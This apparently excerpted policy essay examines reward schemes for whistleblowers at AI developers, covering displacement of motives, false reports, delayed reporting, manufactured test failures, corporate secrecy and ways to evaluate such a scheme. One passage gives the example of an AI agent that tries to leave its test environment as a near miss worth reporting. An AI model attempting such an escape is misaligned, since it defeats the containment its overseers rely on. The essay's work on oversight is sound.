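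None of these studies concerns a danger that has not yet caused a loss. Lockhart warns that even research on economic crime depends heavily on American data and experiments, and that reports people decide not to make are especially hard to measure. In Beri and Baker's sample, only six of the 30 cases involved safety violations. According to IZA World of Labor, which summarises economic research for policymakers, about 60 percent of empirical studies of reporting inside companies ask people what they would do in an imaginary situation. Their answers may overstate how willing they would be to report at work.

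### Whether payment displaces conscience

Some psychologists think that paying people for a good deed can weaken their moral reasons for doing it. Researchers can test this by offering a reward to some people and not to others.

In *Motivating Whistleblowers*, Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017) ran a laboratory experiment in which a company gained by breaking the law at the public's expense. Rewards made employees significantly more likely to report it and did not substantially displace their other motives. Schmolke and Utikal tested rewards of 10 and 50 points, which were later exchanged for money. Both increased reporting, as did fines for staying silent and direct instructions to report. Their participants reported more often when the misconduct hurt them personally, which will rarely be true of an AI engineer who knows about a danger to strangers.

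Fiorin found the opposite in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, a field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan education ministry. He asked them to report confidentially on whether their colleagues came to work. He offered some of them money, and told some about penalties that absent colleagues might face. Among those who knew about the penalties, 15 percent of employees who weren't offered money reported a colleague, compared with about 10 percent of those who were, a reduction of 32 percent. Where the reports seemed to have no consequences, the offer of money increased reporting. People apparently disliked being paid to harm someone they knew.

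Beri and Baker cite Wallmeier's *The Hidden Costs of Whistleblower Protection* (2023) as suggesting that the evidence on this question is conflicting. But the paper mainly reports Wallmeier's own experiment on legal protection. The conflict in its short literature review is essentially between the Butler and Fiorin experiments, which differ in many ways besides their results.

The most obvious difference is the size of the reward. Fiorin's was only about $1.30. In a survey experiment by Feldman and Lobel, a $1,000 reward slightly reduced people's willingness to report, while $1 million increased it. Another study found that $56,000 made people more willing to report tax fraud. Nyreröd and Spagnolo conclude that displacement is a problem only for small rewards. The $700,000 and $1 million rewards on the sample severity scale should therefore be safe, but the $10,000 at Level 1 falls in a range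 these studies did not test.

South Korea's experience also suggests that small rewards draw few reports. Its antitrust regulator set a maximum reward of about $19,000 in 2002 and raised it to $94,000 the next year because too few people were reporting. The maximum reached roughly $1 million in 2005 and $2.8 million in 2012.

A reward could also discourage reporting by people who don't qualify for it. ASIS International's *Whistleblowing Money v. Motivation* (2018) explains that people who come to see reporting as a way to earn money may be less likely to report when no reward is offered. An AI engineer, for example, might keep quiet about a danger that isn't on the agency's list. *Environmental Governance and Whistleblower Rewards* (2025), one of the few studies outside fraud, found that rewards both encouraged and discouraged reporting. The discouraging effect was weaker among people who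 cared more about others, which is reassuring because they are the people whose conscience a reward might displace.

An agency can reduce both risks by saying clearly that it wants reports of unlisted dangers and sometimes pays for them. It should also let people decline the money, as one Deutsche Bank employee did with a large SEC reward.

### False and inflated reports

Rewards give people a reason to invent dangers, but exaggerating a real one is easier. On the sample scale, an employee could raise a reward from $700,000 to $1 million by describing strong safeguards as weak.

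Nyreröd and Spagnolo find little or no evidence that fabrication is common under existing schemes, but experiments suggest it could become a problem if the rules are too loose. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider (2020) compared protecting anyone who claimed to believe an offence had occurred with protecting only those who could support the claim with facts. The looser rule produced more true reports and more false ones. Prosecutors then had less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. Requiring facts reduced these problems.

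An agency should suspect employees of exaggerating dangers if its expert panel often grades their reports below the level they claimed. If the share of reports that pass the first check falls, more people may be inventing dangers, although honest employees may also be misunderstanding the rules.

The two independent checks described earlier should catch most false reports. Requiring a sworn statement would discourage people from sending them, since a whistleblower who lies to an American court can face up to five years in prison. But an engineer might be afraid to swear that a model is dangerous when she can't be certain. The form should therefore ask her to separate what she saw, what other people told her and what she thinks it means. She would then risk prosecution only for lying about what she knew, not for an honest mistake about the danger.

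According to IZA World of Labor, requiring detailed evidence or banning anonymous reports discourages false reports by making all reports, including true ones, harder to submit. For AI, it would be better to accept anonymous reports and require a name, a sworn statement and documents only from people who want a reward.

### Late reports

An employee may delay a report if she expects to be paid more later. Suppose a scheme pays $100,000 for reporting a danger and $1 million for reporting it after an accident. She thinks there is a 20 percent chance of an accident in the next six months. If she waits until then, her expected reward is:

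**0.2 × $1,000,000 + 0.8 × $100,000 = $280,000**

That is nearly three times what she would get today. A colleague might report first and leave her with nothing, but even if the chance of that is 50 percent, waiting is worth $140,000 on average.

Nyreröd and Spagnolo think the risk of losing this race discourages delay in practice. They also cite a finding that 83 percent of SEC whistleblowers reported internally before going to the agency, which is hard to reconcile with a secret plan to wait. But the risk is smaller when only two or three people know about a danger, as may often happen in AI.

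The agency could deduct 10 percent from the reward for each month the employee waits to report after discovering the danger. The table applies this to a danger rated Level 3 on the sample scale that rises to Level 4 if the safeguards fail.

| Months after discovery | Still Level 3 | Now Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700,000 | $1,000,000 |
| 1 | $630,000 | $900,000 |
| 3 | $510,000 | $729,000 |
| 6 | $372,000 | $531,000 |
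| 12 | $198,000 | $282,000 |

An employee who waits six months now loses money even if the safeguards fail in the meantime. Waiting one month makes financial sense only if she thinks the safeguards have more than a 26 percent chance of failing in that time. With the original Level 3 reward of $250,000, a chance of about 4 percent would have been enough.

The deduction alone can't correct a badly designed scale. In the first example, it would reduce the value of waiting six months from $280,000 to about $149,000, which is still more than the $100,000 available today. The scheme should therefore also base the reward on the level of danger when the employee discovered it, so that she gains nothing if the danger gets worse.

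A steep deduction could deter people who need time to work up the courage to report. At least 67 percent of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample first reported within a year of discovering the problem, but some took longer. An engineer who waited a year would be offered only $198,000 and might never report. The agency could give everyone 30 days to get legal advice before the deduction starts, and cap the deduction at half the reward. The minimum at Level 3 would then be $350,000, about enough to cover the Anthropic engineer's expected loss if the law returned half of it.

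To spot deliberate delay, officials can compare the date of the report with the dates on the employee's documents. A group of reports soon after an accident, all with evidence from months before, would suggest that employees had waited to report. Officials can also check access logs in case an employee gives a false date of discovery.

### Manufactured findings

Lockhart notes that British financial regulators worried that rewards would encourage market participants to entrap one another. An AI evaluator controls the test, so she wouldn't need to entrap anyone. She could remove a safeguard, give the model instructions that no real user would give, or keep trying until the model failed.

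Suppose a model breaks a rule once in every 1,000 attempts on average, and the developer's limit is once in 100. An evaluator who runs 1,000 attempts has a 63 percent chance of seeing at least one failure, and with 5,000 attempts the chance is over 99 percent. If she reports the failure without the number of attempts, the model looks dangerous even though it is well within the limit.

She could also hide a bad result and then report the release, but the rule that evaluators must first record a problem in the usual way should prevent this.

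The agency should be suspicious if a failure appears only in the reporter's own tests, or if she could change the settings, the limit or the safeguards. It should ask for a record of every attempt, as suggested for bounties.

An evaluator's job is to try hard to make a model fail, so a rule against provoking failures would punish good testing. She should remain eligible for a reward if she explains how she produced the result, but should get nothing if she hides what she did or creates the danger herself. The American tax scheme similarly refuses rewards to people who "planned and initiated" the wrongdoing. If several participants are working together, keeping the reward below what they would lose is a further safeguard.

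### Secrecy inside companies

Companies can also respond to rewards by telling their staff less. McCombs School of Business' *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire* describes an economic model by Ronghuo Zheng of the University of Texas at Austin and Lin Nan of Purdue University. In the model, a manager discovers a defect and decides whether to tell a worker, who can then either fix it or report it to the authorities.

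With a moderate reward, managers tell workers about a defect, and workers usually fix it and sometimes report it. With a very large reward, workers become more likely to report the defect than to fix it. Managers expect this, so they keep the information to themselves. External reports then fall too, because workers don't know what there is to report. Nobody fixes the defect, and it may eventually cause a catastrophe.

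A simplified example shows how a larger reward could have this effect. Suppose an unfixed flaw would cost a developer $5 million on average, and an external report would cost it $20 million. If there is a 10 percent chance that the engineer would report the flaw, the expected cost of telling her is $2 million, so it makes sense for the manager to tell her and get the flaw fixed. If a larger reward raises the chance to 40 percent, the expected cost rises to $8 million, and the manager keeps quiet. Above 25 percent, the expected cost of telling her is higher than that of leaving the flaw unfixed.

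The developer counts only its own losses. If the flaw could kill thousands of people in another country, the cost to the developer might still be $5 million, and the manager would still hide it.

Zheng uses Theranos, a blood-testing start-up, to illustrate the danger of secrecy. Its founder, Elizabeth Holmes, restricted information about faulty devices that later produced unreliable results and led to wrong diagnoses. But the example doesn't show that rewards caused the secrecy. The model is purely theoretical, and it can't be used to judge whether $700,000 is a moderate or excessive reward.

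Other research makes the mechanism more plausible. In the model in *Leaks, disclosures and internal communication* (Banerjee, Hu and Kim, 2024), stronger incentives for whistleblowers reduce misconduct but lead managers to manipulate what they tell employees. In a related laboratory experiment by Wallmeier, a manager could embezzle money, an employee could report it, and the manager then decided how much money to entrust to the employee. When employees had both anonymity and protection from financial punishment, embezzlement fell, but so did cooperation. The experiment tested protection rather than rewards, so anything that makes reporting easier may also increase secrecy.

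Zheng and Nan assume that the manager learns of the defect first, which is only partly true of AI. In Report A, the failed evaluation, the evaluators would normally see the result before their managers did. But managers could keep them from learning whether the company had released the model, or what it had told the regulator. Since the proposed list rewards reports of concealment, a developer would want to hide this information from them.

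A regulator could look for signs such as a sudden fall in the number of people who can open test results, or managers who start to discuss safety only in meetings without notes. Several rules would make secrecy less attractive:

- The developer must share each serious test result with a minimum number of safety staff, and tell them what it decided to do about it.
- It must keep a log of who received the result, and pay a penalty if it leaves someone out.
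- It gets a much smaller penalty if it told its staff promptly and was already fixing the flaw when someone reported it.

Suppose the last rule cut the cost of a report in the example from $20 million to $5 million. Telling the engineer would then cost an expected $2 million, even with a 40 percent chance of a report, which is less than the cost of leaving the flaw unfixed. The proposed scheme also pays nothing for a flaw that the developer fixes before release without hiding anything, so a manager who acts promptly should have little to fear.

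### Safety reports without cash

The Aviation Safety Reporting System in the United States has collected safety reports since 1976 without paying for them. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report confidentially. The space agency NASA runs the system for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates the industry. NASA removes names and other identifying details, looks for patterns and warns the industry about hazards.

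People who report get limited immunity instead of money. If a pilot breaks a rule by mistake and files a report within 10 days, the FAA generally won't fine her or suspend her licence, even if it learns of the violation from another source. The immunity doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, and a pilot can't get it if the FAA has found her in violation during the previous five years.

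This works well for honest mistakes. Pilots have less reason to fear NASA because it doesn't regulate airlines, and they aren't paid for reports, so they have no financial reason to exaggerate or delay. The 10-day limit also encourages prompt reports.

It would work less well for the three AI reports. A pilot often reports her own mistake and wants protection from the regulator, but the employee in Report A wants to report her managers' decision and needs protection from her employer. Immunity from a government fine would do little for her. An anonymised database also couldn't show that a particular developer had hidden a particular result.

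But a similar system would be useful for near misses, such as an AI agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. One near miss may be too minor to earn a reward, yet a pattern across several developers could reveal a serious problem. An engineer who had accidentally given the agent too much access could report it without losing her job, provided the law also stopped her employer from punishing her. A legislature could use confidential reports for mistakes and near misses, and offer cash only when someone has to expose an employer.

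IZA World of Labor notes that explicitly promising protection from retaliation in a company's hotline policy can make people less willing to report, because the promise reminds them of the danger.

### How to tell whether a scheme works

The number of reports is a poor measure of success. A few people can send thousands of useless ones, and a scheme that deters developers from hiding dangers might eventually receive fewer reports. The number of unreported dangers would be much more informative. Tutton and Brand (2024), in *Corporate Whistleblowers and Financial Incentives*, think a significant amount of corporate misconduct in Australia probably goes undetected, but nobody can count it directly.

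Random audits would let the agency estimate what share of problems employees report. Suppose auditors who know nothing about the agency's reports find 10 hidden problems at AI developers, and employees had already reported four of them. This suggests that employees report about 40 percent of such problems. If the agency confirmed 20 reports that year, there were probably about 50 problems in total, 30 of which nobody reported. With only 10 problems in the audit, the estimate is very uncertain, and the true share could easily be anywhere from 12 to 74 percent. The estimate would also be too high if auditors and employees tended to notice the same obvious problems. But several years of audits could show whether the share was rising.

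| Measure | Good sign | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of problems found by auditors that employees had already reported | Rises | Both groups may miss well-hidden problems |
| Time from discovery to report | Falls | Employees may give a false date of discovery |
| Share of trial reports, with known answers, that officials judge correctly | Stays high | Real reports may be harder to judge |
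| Number of staff who receive serious test results | Stays steady or rises | Developers may leave out the important details |
| Share of confirmed reports that lead to a correction | Rises | Developers may make token changes |

Correcting reported problems improves safety and may also encourage further reports. *Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) found in experiments that people were willing to report, and misconduct fell substantially, when punishment was severe and certain. Without such punishment, a reporting system could make matters worse. An AI agency that paid employees promptly but let developers carry on as before might therefore stop receiving reports. Stubben and Welch (2020), in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems*, analysed nearly two million internal reports from more than 1,000 American companies, including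 how much information each report contained. An agency could collect similar data from AI developers to see whether employees were giving up on internal reports or putting less detail into them.

To find out whether rewards change what people report, the agency could introduce them for half of the listed findings a year before the rest, choosing the first half at random. If reports of those findings rose while reports of the others stayed the same, the rewards would probably be the reason. If reports of the unpaid findings fell, the rewards might be discouraging people from reporting anything that doesn't pay, and the agency could change the scheme before extending it.
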